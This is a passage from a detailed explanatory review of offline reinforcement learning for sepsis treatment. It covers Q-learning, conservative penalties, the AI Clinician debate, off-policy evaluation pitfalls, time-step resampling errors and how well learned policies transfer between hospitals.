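The state is the program's description of the patient, which in real models includes dozens of measurements. The action is the treatment during that block, and the reward is a number that scores the result. A policy is a rule that maps each state to a treatment. The behaviour policy is the one the clinicians in the records followed, which researchers usually express as probabilities. For example, among patients who looked like this one at hour 4, clinicians might have started norepinephrine for 70% and given the other 30% only fluid.

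The state leaves out anything that nobody recorded, such as a doctor's reason for holding back fluid.

### Copying what clinicians usually do

The simplest treatment model copies the clinicians, a method called behaviour cloning. The program learns to predict the clinicians' action from the patient's state, then recommends that action. It ignores the reward, so a dose that preceded a death counts as much as one that preceded a recovery.

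The program copies local practices, including doses and a unit's threshold for adding vasopressin. It also copies omissions. If doctors rarely start a vasopressor outside intensive care, the program will rarely suggest one there, whether they worry about the drug or have no ward nurses trained to give it.

A program that copies clinicians can also be more rigid than they are. If clinicians give only fluid to 60% of patients in a given clinical state and start norepinephrine for the other 40%, a program that always recommends the most common action will recommend only fluid for all of them.

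*Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (Matsson, Litman and Johansson, 2025) fits a decision tree to clinicians' records. The tree uses a series of simple questions to sort patients into groups whom clinicians treated alike. The policy recommends each group's most common treatment, or offers the two or three most common. Another version chooses whichever of those few treatments had the best average outcome in the group. Matsson and colleagues see following common practice as an advantage because it reduces unwarranted variation between doctors.

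They tried this on 11,482 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, with 25 possible combinations of fluid and vasopressor dose. The tree predicted clinicians' choices almost as well as a neural network that used the patient's full history (an AUROC of 0.87 compared with 0.88). On a scale from −100 (every patient dies) to +100 (every patient survives), they estimated a value of 74 for a policy of always giving the most common treatment and 72 for the clinicians' actual care. Across 50 random splits of the data, the middle half of the estimates for the policy ran from 67 to 83, so it may be no better than the clinicians' care. Matsson and colleagues argue that doctors can read the policy and that researchers can evaluate it with more confidence than one that departs further from the records, but they do not promise that it improves on clinicians' care.

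They also describe the policy as drawing on clinicians' collective expertise. A majority vote can remove the quirks of individual doctors, but all the doctors in this dataset worked at one Boston hospital, so any habit they shared stays in the tree. A hospital that adopts such a policy can at least read it and look for rules its own staff would not follow.

### Learning from outcomes

Offline reinforcement learning also uses the rewards. It searches recorded decisions and outcomes for a better policy, without trying anything on patients. Most clinical studies have used some form of Q-learning, which estimates a value Q(s, a) for giving treatment a in state s. The value is the total reward to expect if the patient gets that treatment now and the best available treatment afterwards. The program goes through the records one step at a time and adjusts its estimates:

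Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward for the step and s′ is the next state. The maximum runs over the treatments a′ the program could recommend in that state. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count slightly less, and η sets the size of each adjustment.

Suppose the current value of starting norepinephrine for the invented patient at hour 4 is 40, and the best treatment at hour 8 has a value of 70. With γ at 0.99 and η at 0.1, the target is 0 + 0.99 × 70 = 69.3, and the value rises from 40 to about 43. As the program repeats this update over thousands of records, the values of earlier decisions come to reflect the final reward.

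Taking the maximum also leads to errors. Suppose the records contain 200 patients in the same state, all at their last decision. Clinicians gave 160 of them a low dose of norepinephrine, and 128 of those survived, so the low dose has a value of 60. Only two patients got a high dose, and both survived, so the high dose has a value of 100 and the program recommends it.

If the true survival rate with the high dose were 70%, both patients would still survive 49% of the time. With five such rare treatments, each tried on two patients, the chance that at least one has a perfect record is about 97%. Taking the maximum then selects the treatment with the luckiest results. The error also spreads, because every earlier decision that leads to this state gets credit for the inflated value. A neural network can add to the error by giving a high value to a dose that nobody in that state ever received.

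In a video game, the program would try the treatment, see it fail and lower its estimate. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, explain that a program limited to old records never gets this correction. Their solution is a penalty that lowers the value of treatments with little support in the records. In its simplest form, for a small table of states and treatments, each estimate becomes

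usual target − α × μ(a | s) ÷ β(a | s)

where β is the share of patients in that state to whom clinicians gave the treatment, μ spreads the penalty over the possible treatments, and α sets its strength. In the example, β is 80% for the low dose and 1% for the high dose. If μ is equal for all 25 treatments and α is 12, the low dose drops from 60 to 59.4 and the high dose from 100 to 52, so the program now recommends the low dose. With α at 5, the high dose would still win with a value of 80, so the result depends on how strong a penalty the researchers choose. The full method concentrates the penalty on treatments with high estimated values, and also raises the values of treatments that clinicians gave.

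### What "safe" means here

The penalty depends on how often clinicians used a treatment, not on why they avoided it. It would be just as large if the high dose really saved 95% of patients and this hospital simply didn't use it.

Imagine a second hospital with 200 similar patients, where 160 got the high dose, two got the low dose, and about 80% survived on either. A conservative program trained there would probably recommend the high dose, while one trained at the first hospital would recommend the low one. Both would be "safe" in the sense of staying close to what their own hospital's clinicians did.

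*medR* (2026) describes batch-constrained Q-learning and implicit Q-learning as common "safe" offline methods. The first considers only treatments that clinicians were reasonably likely to give to a patient in a similar state, and the second learns without estimating the value of treatments absent from the records. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) reports agreement with clinicians as a separate result, alongside policy quality and safety.

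Staying close to recorded practice is a sensible precaution because it rules out doses that no doctor there would have given. Kumar and colleagues also proved that, with a strong enough penalty, the estimated value of the learned policy is very unlikely to exceed its true value. But the proof applies only to the setting that produced the data, so the guarantee no longer holds if patients at another hospital respond differently to the same dose, perhaps because nurses there adjust it less often.

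Conservative methods also can't fix misleading comparisons within the records. If doctors reserved a high dose for the sickest patients, many of whom died, the program may wrongly learn that the dose is harmful. Zhao therefore treats conservatism as evidence about an algorithm's statistical behaviour and "not a certificate of clinical safety".

### Limits inferred from what clinicians avoid

Some researchers add explicit limits, so that the program has to maximise its reward while keeping a second total, called the cost, below a ceiling. People can define the cost by hand. For example, *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (2026) sets a safety limit at a lactate of 8.5 mmol/L. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) similarly began their examination of an existing treatment program by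 defining four clinical hazards. Staff at another hospital can read a limit defined by hand and disagree with it.

Writing such rules for every kind of patient is difficult, so other researchers try to infer them from what clinicians did. The robotics paper *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) explains that if an expert passes up an action that would have earned a high reward, the algorithm assumes that a constraint ruled it out.

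Fang, Liu and Gong (2024), in *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare*, applied this to sepsis patients in MIMIC-III. They treated the recorded care as expert care and trained a model to imitate it. They then used that model to generate treatment sequences with unrealistically high rewards, assuming that pursuing such rewards leads to unsafe treatment. They trained a second model to give the generated sequences a high penalty and the clinicians' real ones a low penalty. Finally, they trained a treatment policy that had to keep the penalty low.

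Without such a limit, a standard method recommended vasopressor doses above 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute 7.4% of the time, compared with 2.3% for the clinicians. It also changed the dose by more than 0.75 between consecutive steps 21% of the time, compared with 2.5% for the clinicians. With the learned cost, both of the method's figures fell to zero.

The new policy's vasopressor dose never went above 0.11, near the bottom of the range that Fang and colleagues call typical (0.1 to 0.2). A patient in severe shock may need much more, so the policy may not be safe for them. The paper also reports that the average distance from the clinicians' vasopressor doses is 1.13 for this policy and 0.32 for one that gives no vasopressor. These averages can't both be right if the policy's highest dose is 0.11, unless the figures use different units.

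The learned cost rose with lactate, organ scores and the death rate, and the researchers took this as a sign that the cost reflects the quality of decisions. But very sick patients have high lactate and often die even when their doctors do everything right, so the cost may partly measure how ill the patient is.

A learned limit can also reflect a hospital's resources. Suppose a hospital allows norepinephrine above 0.1 only when a nurse can stay at the bedside to adjust it. At night it has one nurse for every three patients, so doctors keep the dose at 0.1 and give more fluid instead. The records contain few higher doses, even for patients whose blood pressure stayed low, so an algorithm could infer that doses above 0.1 are dangerous. If a hospital with one nurse per patient used that limit, the program would hold back doses that the hospital's staff could give safely. Similarly, an algorithm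 might treat a pharmacy's shortage of vasopressin as a medical reason to avoid the drug.

Moving a program in the opposite direction, from the well-staffed hospital, could be worse. The program might learn a limit of 0.4 there, and then recommend 0.3 at a hospital where nobody would be free to respond if the patient's heart rhythm changed.

These hospitals are invented, but robotics researchers have studied the same problem. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) covers experts whose controls prevent them from demonstrating the most efficient way to do a task. *Your Learned Constraint* argues that the algorithm marks as off limits both the failure the expert wants to avoid and the situations from which that failure can no longer be prevented. Those situations depend on how the system behaves. A car with weak brakes, for example, has to stay further from a cliff than one with good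 brakes. The paper concludes that learned constraints do not transfer easily between systems that behave differently.

### The AI Clinician

The best-known program of this kind is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues introduced in 2018 in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They trained it on 80% of a set of 17,083 intensive-care admissions with sepsis from the MIMIC-III database. The data ran from up to 24 hours before the estimated onset of sepsis to 48 hours after it, in four-hour blocks with 48 variables each. A clustering algorithm sorted the blocks into 750 groups of similar readings, and each group became a state.

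The action was the total fluid and the highest vasopressor dose in a block, each at one of five levels. Komorowski (2019), in *Machine Learning Approaches to Optimise the Management of Patients with Sepsis*, his doctoral thesis, gives the levels and how often clinicians used them:

| Level | Fluid in four hours | Share of blocks | Vasopressor (micrograms per kilogram per minute) | Share of blocks |
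|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 23% | None | 83% |
| 2 | Up to 50 mL | 19% | Up to 0.08 | 4% |
| 3 | 50–180 mL | 20% | 0.08–0.22 | 4% |
| 4 | 180–530 mL | 19% | 0.22–0.45 | 4% |
| 5 | More than 530 mL | 19% | More than 0.45 | 5% |

The grid depends on local practice. Levels 2 to 5 divide the doses in one Boston hospital's records into four equal groups, and the program recommends the median dose of the level it chooses. For the top vasopressor level, it recommends 0.68, the median of the highest group of doses at that hospital.

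The reward was +100 for a patient who was alive after 90 days and −100 for one who was not, with no intermediate rewards. The team counted how often each treatment had led from one state to another and used those counts to simulate a patient. It then calculated the policy with the highest expected reward in the simulation using policy iteration, which works backwards from outcomes much as Q-learning does.

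Rare treatments were a problem here too. Of the 18,800 combinations of state and treatment, 72.5% never occurred in the training records. Komorowski found that the program favored rare events, such as a very sick patient who suddenly recovered, even when they were probably errors in the data. He removed transitions that occurred five times or fewer, which limited the program to treatments that clinicians had used a fair number of times.

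The team also excluded patients whose doctors had withdrawn treatment, because those doctors were no longer trying to keep the patient alive and their decisions would have been misleading examples. The team could only estimate who these patients were, based on deaths that came soon after a vasopressor was stopped.

Komorowski estimated a value of 82 for the program's policy and 54 for the clinicians' care, based on Boston patients whose records were not used in training. On average, the program recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than clinicians had given. The team also tested the policy on records from other American hospitals. The death rate there was lowest among patients whose doses had been close to the program's suggestions, though those patients may have been easier to treat.

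### Objections to its design

Jeter, Josef and colleagues argued in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) that four-hour blocks are too long. A vasopressor raises blood pressure almost at once, so a patient's pressure can collapse and recover within one block. They also warned that averaging over a block can hide the low pressure that led doctors to start the drug.

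In their reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues agreed that four-hour blocks are "quite coarse" and called them a compromise, since many measurements are infrequent. Komorowski's thesis suggests that one or two hours would probably have worked equally well. *Exploring a Graph-based Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) still uses the original design's four-hour blocks, 25 actions and reward based only on survival, but *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (2025) replaces the grid of actions with continuous doses.

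Jeter and colleagues also objected to the reward. Doctors give fluids and vasopressors to correct low blood pressure over minutes or hours, and a program rewarded only for survival at 90 days has no direct way to learn this. Komorowski and colleagues replied that survival is what matters to patients, and that treatments which improve short-term measurements can reduce it. They added that nobody knows the best blood pressure for each patient, and that trials comparing different targets had found no difference in deaths.

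Rewarding the program for reaching a blood pressure of 65 mmHg would build one protocol into it. But rewarding it for a later outcome also causes a problem, because the AI Clinician's data stop 48 hours after the onset of sepsis, and the last recorded dose gets credit or blame for everything that happens over the following weeks. Komorowski acknowledges this in the thesis.

Newer programs often reward short-term improvement as well. *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL* rewards a drop in an organ score based on SOFA and penalises heavy vasopressor use. But starting norepinephrine itself raises the SOFA score, so such a reward can count a necessary treatment as harm.

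The most serious clinical objection to the AI Clinician was that it might give vasopressors to patients with normal blood pressure. Jeter and colleagues said doctors would universally regard this as harmful. The program's developers replied that doctors disagree about when to start these drugs. They cited a randomised trial in which early norepinephrine improved control of shock, and noted that the program mostly suggested low doses. But they accepted that it could have learned some incorrect decisions.

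Every policy learned in *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care* also chose to give fluid or vasopressor more often than clinicians, who gave neither about 25% of the time. Clinicians may be undertreating some patients, or the method may favour less common actions because their values are less certain.

The authors defended the program's safety mainly by arguing that it chooses only among treatments that clinicians gave fairly often. They reported that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended treatment. In the other 237 states, nearly a third of the total, 5% or fewer had received it.

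Jeter and colleagues also built their own version, with one-hour blocks and 5,366 patients who had all received both fluids and vasopressors. They presented one patient whose blood pressure stayed below 65 mmHg for hours while the program recommended no treatment. Komorowski and colleagues objected that this was a different model, trained on different patients, and that a single hand-picked case proves little. The patient was also unusual, because the patient's doctors had tolerated a mean pressure of 50 mmHg for more than ten hours with little or no increase in vasopressor.

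Reviewing individual cases can still reveal mistakes that averages hide. In *Trajectory Inspection* (2020), clinicians reviewed another sepsis policy with four-hour steps. One patient was recovering well, and doctors had greatly reduced or stopped both treatments. The program recommended restarting them at larger doses, which would probably have increased the risk of fluid in the lungs. The simulation behind the policy also discharged patients from intensive care while still on vasopressors, which contradicts normal practice.

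The AI Clinician's developers said from the start that it needed testing in live care, and in their 2019 reply they called it "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly to patients.

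## Why can a learned treatment policy look safe on the records it came from?

Komorowski's estimates for the AI Clinician, 82 for the program's policy and 54 for the clinicians' care, both came from records of patients whose clinicians had not followed the program. Researchers call this off-policy evaluation, which means using records of care under one policy to estimate how another would have done. It supplies nearly all the evidence in the field. In *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) reviewed 50 healthcare studies of offline reinforcement learning. Three had tested their policies in human trials and two in simulations, while the other 45 relied on old records alone.

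### Weighting the records

The usual method, importance sampling, gives the most weight to patients whose doctors happened to do what the new policy would have done. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) compares it to picking out the matching records. For each patient, the researcher works out one ratio per recorded decision and multiplies the ratios together:

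weight = product over decisions of [chance that the new policy makes the recorded choice ÷ chance that the clinicians make it]

The policy's estimated value is then a weighted average of what happened to the patients:

value = Σ (weight × outcome) ÷ Σ weight

Dividing by the sum of the weights makes this weighted importance sampling. Here are four invented patients, with survival scored as 100 and death as 0:

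| Patient | Chance of the recorded treatment under the new policy | Chance under the clinicians | Weight | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 5% | 10 | Survived |
| B | 40% | 40% | 1 | Died |
| C | 30% | 30% | 1 | Survived |
| D | 0% | 50% | 0 | Died |

The new policy scores 1,100 ÷ 12, or about 92, while the clinicians' care scores 50. But if patient A had died, the policy would have scored 8. Nearly everything depends on one person, and the effective sample size shows this:

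effective sample size = (Σ weight)² ÷ Σ weight²

The effective sample size here is 12² ÷ (10² + 1² + 1² + 0²) = 144 ÷ 102, so the four records carry as much information as about 1.4 equally weighted ones.

The problem is much worse in real stays, which involve many decisions. If a policy always recommends a single treatment, one disagreement with the doctors gives a record a weight of zero. The AI Clinician's data cover up to 72 hours per patient, or 18 four-hour blocks. If a policy had a 70% chance of matching the doctors in each block, independently of the others, it would match only about 16 of every 10,000 full-length records throughout. The size of the database is therefore a poor measure of the strength of the evidence. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, which Komorowski and Celi co-wrote in 2019, likewise notes that the effective sample size depends on which policy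 the researchers propose.

*Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) reports this problem in 18,377 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III. On its scale, where 100 means that everyone survives, the clinicians' care scored 94.1. Policies with a small effective sample size scored close to 100, and scores fell as the effective sample size grew. One policy scored 96.9 on a test set of about 2,750 stays, but its effective sample size was 2.2, so the score rested on the equivalent of about two stays. When 94% of patients survive, two stays drawn at random will both end in survival nearly nine times in ten, so a sample that small will usually produce a high score.

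A researcher who trains dozens of policies and keeps the one with the highest score will therefore tend to pick one that few records support. Sun and Tang guarded against this by setting a minimum effective sample size, which they had to choose by hand. One policy that met the minimum used four-hour steps and scored 94.9, with an effective sample size of 162. The 95% confidence interval for its score ran from 92.5 to 96.7, so the policy may be no better than the clinicians' care.

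### Reasons the record leaves out

A comparison can have a large effective sample size and still be biased. Imagine 100 patients with identical recorded measurements. Doctors think 50 of them look well and give them no vasopressor, and 45 of those survive. The other 50 look grey, so doctors give them the vasopressor norepinephrine, and 30 survive. To evaluate a policy of never giving a vasopressor, we give each untreated patient a weight of 2 and each treated patient a weight of 0. The estimated survival rate is 90% under the policy, compared with 75% under the doctors' care, and the effective sample size is 50. But the policy's estimate is based only on patients who didn't need the drug. If a hospital adopted the policy, the grey patients would also go without norepinephrine, and more of them would probably die.

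Other methods depend on the same records. Fitted Q-evaluation trains a model much as Q-learning does, but it assumes the policy under test makes every later decision, instead of taking the maximum value over possible treatments. It has no weights that can become very large, but it can give a seemingly reliable estimate for a treatment that hardly any patient received. "Doubly robust" methods combine weights with such a model. Zhao points out that even these are still limited by the recorded state and the estimated behaviour policy.

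Guesses about rare treatments can greatly affect how safe a policy looks. ICU-Sepsis, a public benchmark built from MIMIC-III, simulates patients so that researchers can compare policies. It estimates a treatment's effect in a given patient state only if clinicians gave the treatment in that state more than 20 times. For every other treatment, it uses the average effect of the common ones by default. Researchers can instead set the simulation so that the patient dies after any of these rarer treatments.

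Alif, Mustari and Afrin (2026), in *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?*, tried both settings. Under the default, 78% of simulated patients survived with a policy that picked treatments at random, about the same as with the clinicians' policy. Under the harsher assumption, fewer than 1% survived with the random policy and 42% with the clinicians' policy. How safe a policy looks can therefore depend largely on a software setting.

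### Describing the patient too late

Errors can also arise earlier, when researchers divide a continuous record into time steps. For example, a patient's mean blood pressure might be 56 mmHg from 08:00 until a nurse starts norepinephrine at 09:00, then 72 until 12:00. The average for the four-hour block is 68. If the researchers use that average as the state and the drug as the action, it will look as if a doctor chose norepinephrine for a patient with a pressure of 68.

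If another patient stays at 56 for the whole block and gets no drug, the data will show a doctor withholding norepinephrine at 56. A program that learned from many such pairs could recommend giving the drug to patients who had already recovered and withholding it from patients who needed it. Jeter and colleagues had feared that the AI Clinician might do something similar.

Tang, Yao and colleagues (2026) examine this kind of timing mismatch in *Off by a beat*, a paper on sepsis treatment in *npj Digital Medicine*. Frost and colleagues explain that any reading taken after a treatment starts may already reflect that treatment, so it can't represent the condition that led the doctor to act. The risk arises wherever researchers group records into fixed intervals, as they did in 43 of the 50 studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed.

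Describing the patient with data from the previous block fixes this. The state would come from 04:00 to 08:00 and the action from 08:00 to 12:00, so the program never has data on a drug's effect before deciding whether to give it. This only requires shifting the existing records by one block. Sun and Tang arranged their data this way.

Testing on patients left out of training doesn't reveal the error, because researchers usually prepare all the records with the same code before setting some aside. The test records would also show doctors giving norepinephrine at a pressure of 68. A program that had learned to do the same would appear to match their decisions, and patients whose treatment matched its recommendations would tend to do well because the drug had already raised their blood pressure. The program might therefore score higher the more closely it had learned the error. The problem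 would become obvious only at the bedside, because at 09:00 nobody can know the average for a block that ends at noon.

More patients wouldn't help either. In *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation*, Lee, Zou and Kosorok (2026) prove more generally that if data preparation merges patient histories that an evaluation needs to keep apart, no number of extra records can separate them.

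One example uses data from HeartSteps, a study that encouraged people to walk more. For each of 6,590 moments, researchers asked whether the person had taken fewer than 150 steps in the previous 40 minutes. Minute-by-minute step counts were always enough to answer this. When the researchers grouped the counts into 30-minute blocks, between a third and a half of the moments had no definite answer, depending on where the blocks began.

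### Decisions on a fixed clock

Using the previous block also creates a problem. Suppose a patient's blood pressure is normal until 08:50, then drops, and the nurse starts norepinephrine at 09:00. The corrected data show normal readings from 04:00 to 08:00, followed by the drug. The drop appears only in the next state, so the drug appears to have caused the drop it was given to treat.

Frost and colleagues measured how often grouping records into time blocks reverses the order of a glucose reading and the insulin change that followed it. They used MIMIC-IV records from 12,238 intensive-care patients on insulin infusions and paired each abnormal reading with the insulin change that came after it. Staff typically responded to high glucose within about 14 minutes. When the researchers grouped the data into fixed blocks and used the previous block to describe the patient, more than 70% of the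 pairs appeared in the wrong order. Wider blocks reversed more of them. Averaging also hid many episodes of high or low glucose and merged separate insulin decisions.

To find out whether such distortions do harm, they used a diabetes simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for some animal studies. A trained program acted as the clinician, setting insulin doses for virtual patients at irregular intervals of ten minutes to two hours. They then trained policies on the resulting records, either with the original timing or regrouped into fixed intervals, and tested them on virtual patients left out of training.

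*The hidden risks of temporal resampling in clinical reinforcement learning* first reported the harm from grouping patient records into four-hour blocks in February 2026, and fuller results followed in November. Every policy trained on the four-hour blocks did worse than the simulated clinician it had learned from, and up to 60% worse than policies trained on the original timing. But fitted Q-evaluation, run on the regrouped data, predicted results 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved. The method was reasonably accurate when run on data with the original timing.

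Regrouping into ten-minute steps avoided the averaging but still made the policies worse. Frost and colleagues suggest that a program trained this way learns to choose doses as if it could correct them every ten minutes. When the next decision comes two hours later, a dose meant to be brief has run for far too long. A similar mismatch could arise if a hospital borrowed a policy from an intensive care unit where nurses adjust doses more often.

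These results may not carry over fully to sepsis. The simulator described each patient only by glucose, insulin rate, time of day and recent carbohydrates, and averaging may do less damage when a program has dozens of measurements. The timing of decisions was also random, whereas real doctors act sooner when a patient is getting worse. That could make the original timing more useful to a program, but the program could also learn another local habit from it.

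Sepsis records show a much smaller effect. Sun and Tang compared policies with steps of one, two, four and eight hours. Those with one-hour and two-hour steps were the most stable overall, but on four-hour data they scored almost the same as a policy trained with four-hour steps. This doesn't contradict the simulation, because all of Sun and Tang's test data were also in fixed time blocks, and such tests can miss the harm.

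Shorter steps also give a policy more chances to disagree with the clinicians, so fewer records match it. In Sun and Tang's validation data, the largest effective sample size was above 350 with eight-hour steps and about 80 with one-hour steps. Researchers who use shorter steps to record more faithfully when doctors acted may therefore get a less certain estimate of how a policy would do.

### Copying the withdrawal of treatment

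When a patient is dying, the doctors and the family may agree on comfort care instead of trying to prolong life, and staff then stop vasopressors even if lactate is rising. The record shows a very sick patient getting less treatment, usually without indicating that the goal has changed. Hospitals differ greatly in how often this happens. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (Ren and Liao, 2026) cites figures showing that the share of intensive-care deaths that involve withdrawal of life support ranges from 0% to 84% across studies.

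Ren and Liao examined two programs trained on sepsis patients from MIMIC-III. One learned to imitate doctors and had the patient's earlier doses as input. The other, a conservative program, did not have those doses and also learned from outcomes. The imitation program looked better on the standard measures. Its error in predicting the doctors' doses was 0.0098, compared with 0.0742 for the conservative program, and fitted Q-evaluation gave it a slightly higher value (65.3 compared with 63.4).

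The researchers then set each patient's lactate to 15 different levels, from very low to very high, and kept every other input the same. As lactate rose, the conservative program steadily increased treatment, by about 10% overall. The imitator reduced treatment by about 15% at moderate to high levels, then raised it partway back at the most extreme levels. Clinical guidelines would generally call for more treatment as lactate rises.

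According to the paper's abstract, the imitator reduced vasopressors, but this test measured fluids and vasopressors together, so we can't tell which fell. A separate test measured vasopressors alone, comparing patients whose blood pressure was falling with patients who also had a racing heart and rising lactate. The imitator responded almost identically to both groups, although the second group's condition was more urgent. Among later patients from the same Boston hospital, it gave the sicker group less vasopressor.

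Ren and Liao call this "toxic mimicry" and attribute it to comfort care. That is plausible, but they couldn't check it, because the records don't show which patients had changed to comfort care. Another possible explanation is that raising lactate while leaving blood pressure and earlier doses alone creates combinations that rarely occur in real patients, and neural networks can give odd outputs on unfamiliar inputs. The lactate results also come from a single training run of each program.

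The standard measures did not reveal the problem, whatever its cause. A program can achieve a low prediction error by doing what the doctors did, including when they were withdrawing treatment. The AI Clinician's developers tried to exclude patients whose treatment was being withdrawn beforehand, but this works only to the extent that those patients are identified correctly.

### What old records can still rule out

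Zhao defends retrospective evaluation as an early stage of research and objects to treating it as a failed clinical trial. Researchers can use it to identify promising treatment patterns, find where patients respond differently, compare designs, and discard policies that the data don't support, all before any patient is exposed to one. Rejecting a policy takes much less evidence than approving it. A team doesn't need a trial to reject a policy that withdraws treatment as lactate rises, or one whose high score comes from two patients. Ren and Liao also describe their own tests as a screen that a policy has to pass before live testing.

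*EHR-MPC* (2026), which tests sepsis treatments on simulated patients, argues that weighted records and simulations have different weaknesses, so agreement between them is stronger evidence than either alone. This holds only if their errors are independent. If researchers built the simulation from the same misaligned blocks as the test records, the two methods could agree and both be wrong.

Alif and colleagues propose reporting a range instead of a single score. For the lower end, researchers assume that every rarely given treatment is fatal. For the upper end, they assume that such treatments are no better than the average of the common ones or, more cautiously, that they might save everyone. If one policy's worst case beats another's best case, the ranking holds whatever researchers assume about the rare treatments within that range. A policy that uses only common treatments gets the same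 score under every assumption, so researchers can compare such policies without guessing how well rare treatments work.

Few other comparisons pass this test. Among pairs in which at least one policy used rare treatments, only 6.6% had a clear winner under the most cautious assumption. The test could not show that any of the 19 policies in one set beat the clinicians, partly because the clinicians used a rare treatment in nearly half of the simulated stays. Even a clear winner can be wrong if the estimates for common treatments are poor. In a separate sepsis simulation where the researchers knew the correct rankings, about one in ten rankings that passed a less cautious version of the test was false.

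Alif and colleagues note that a policy that fails for lack of data isn't necessarily dangerous. A hospital that uses the same treatments every day might have enough records to judge it.

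## What happens when a learned treatment policy is carried to another hospital?

When researchers move a treatment policy to another hospital, they usually test it only on that hospital's old records, using off-policy evaluation. In these tests, policies from Boston and California have outscored clinicians in many other hospitals. But the more a hospital's practice differs from the policy, the less evidence its records contain about what the policy would do there.

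### From Boston to other hospitals

Komorowski and colleagues trained the AI Clinician on records from one Boston hospital and tested it on 79,073 sepsis admissions at 128 other American hospitals, using records from the Philips program behind eICU. On the scale from −100 to +100, they estimated a value of 84.5 for the AI Clinician's policy and 56.9 for the clinicians' care. The gap was almost the same in Boston, where the estimates were 82 and 54. Under the policy, patients would have been on a vasopressor 30% of the time instead of 17%.

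The two tests measured slightly different things. The outside records did not include deaths after discharge, so the team counted deaths in hospital instead of deaths within 90 days. It also had to apply Sepsis-3 slightly differently.

The team found the lowest death rates among patients whose doses had been close to the program's suggestions. Doctors came close to the suggested vasopressor dose 58% of the time. But patients were on a vasopressor only 17% of the time, so at least 41 of those 58 percentage points must come from periods when doctors gave none. Part of the pattern is probably due to patients who need no vasopressor being less ill and less likely to die, whatever a program recommends.

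Roggeveen, El Hassouni and colleagues (2020), in *Transatlantic transferability of a new reinforcement learning model for optimizing haemodynamic treatment*, argued that most hospitals lack the data and expertise to develop such a model and will have to use one developed elsewhere. They trained a neural-network version of Q-learning on the Boston records and applied the resulting policy to AmsterdamUMCdb. The patients and the doctors' habits differed markedly between the two hospitals, but the policy scored higher than the physicians in both. The researchers also examined its choices at different stages of sepsis and found that it increased treatment as patients got sicker, which is reassuring because some programs do the opposite.

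Like the AI Clinician, this policy recommended more vasopressor and less fluid than doctors gave. The agreement is weaker evidence for this approach than it seems, because both policies were trained on data from the same Boston hospital.

In a 2024 study, the Dutch group tested how much a policy's score depends on the definition of success. It used pooled records of 1,118 admissions of COVID-19 patients on ventilators in 25 Dutch intensive care units. The policies set the oxygen level and the pressure that the ventilator keeps in the lungs between breaths. The group trained 69,120 models using six definitions of success, each with a different balance between short-term improvement and final outcome, and derived two policies from each model. Of these 138,240 policies, 17,182 scored well. When the group scored each of those policies again using the five definitions it had not been trained on,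 44% no longer did well.

All these policies were trained and tested on the same pooled database, so the 44% does not measure how much a policy's performance drops at another hospital. The figure still matters to a hospital that borrows a policy, because the group noted that rewards may need to differ with local guidelines and available data. A policy that performs best under only one definition of success may suit only the hospital that chose it.

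The group also tried limiting each recommendation to one step up or down from the patient's current settings. The limit prevents sudden jumps but also blocks a large change when a patient needs one. Since the program made a decision every hour, it could still move from the lowest pressure range to the highest in three hours.

### A rule for starting vasopressin

*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS; Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) covered the most hospitals of any test of transfer. Each hour, for up to 120 hours after septic shock begins, its program recommends whether to add vasopressin for a patient who is already on norepinephrine. It does not recommend a dose or a time to stop.

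The team trained the program on 3,608 patients at five hospitals of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). It then tested the resulting rule on 10,217 patients from 227 other American hospitals, in three sets of records:

| | Boston (MIMIC-IV) | eICU | University of Pittsburgh Medical Center (UPMC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 1 | 208 | 18 |
| Patients | 3,056 | 910 | 6,251 |
| Patients given vasopressin by clinicians | 47% | 20% | 24% |
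| Patients for whom the rule advised it | 87% | 89% | 87% |
| Median norepinephrine dose when clinicians added it (micrograms per kilogram per minute) | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Median norepinephrine dose when the rule would have added it | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.20 |

The test was narrower than its count of 227 hospitals suggests. Nineteen Boston and UPMC hospitals supplied 91% of the patients, while the eICU hospitals averaged about four patients each.

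Clinicians at UCSF added vasopressin at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.14, while those at UPMC waited until 0.60. The rule would have brought UPMC much closer to UCSF's timing, but it also differed from practice at UCSF, where clinicians gave vasopressin to only 25% of their patients.

Some of the differences may be in the records rather than the care. Ventilation is one of the program's inputs, and the paper lists 57% of UPMC patients as on a ventilator when shock began, compared with 1% in Boston. Komorowski and colleagues had counted 55% of Boston's sepsis patients as ventilated at some point over 72 hours, so the 1% probably comes from how the paper's team extracted the data, or from an error in the table.

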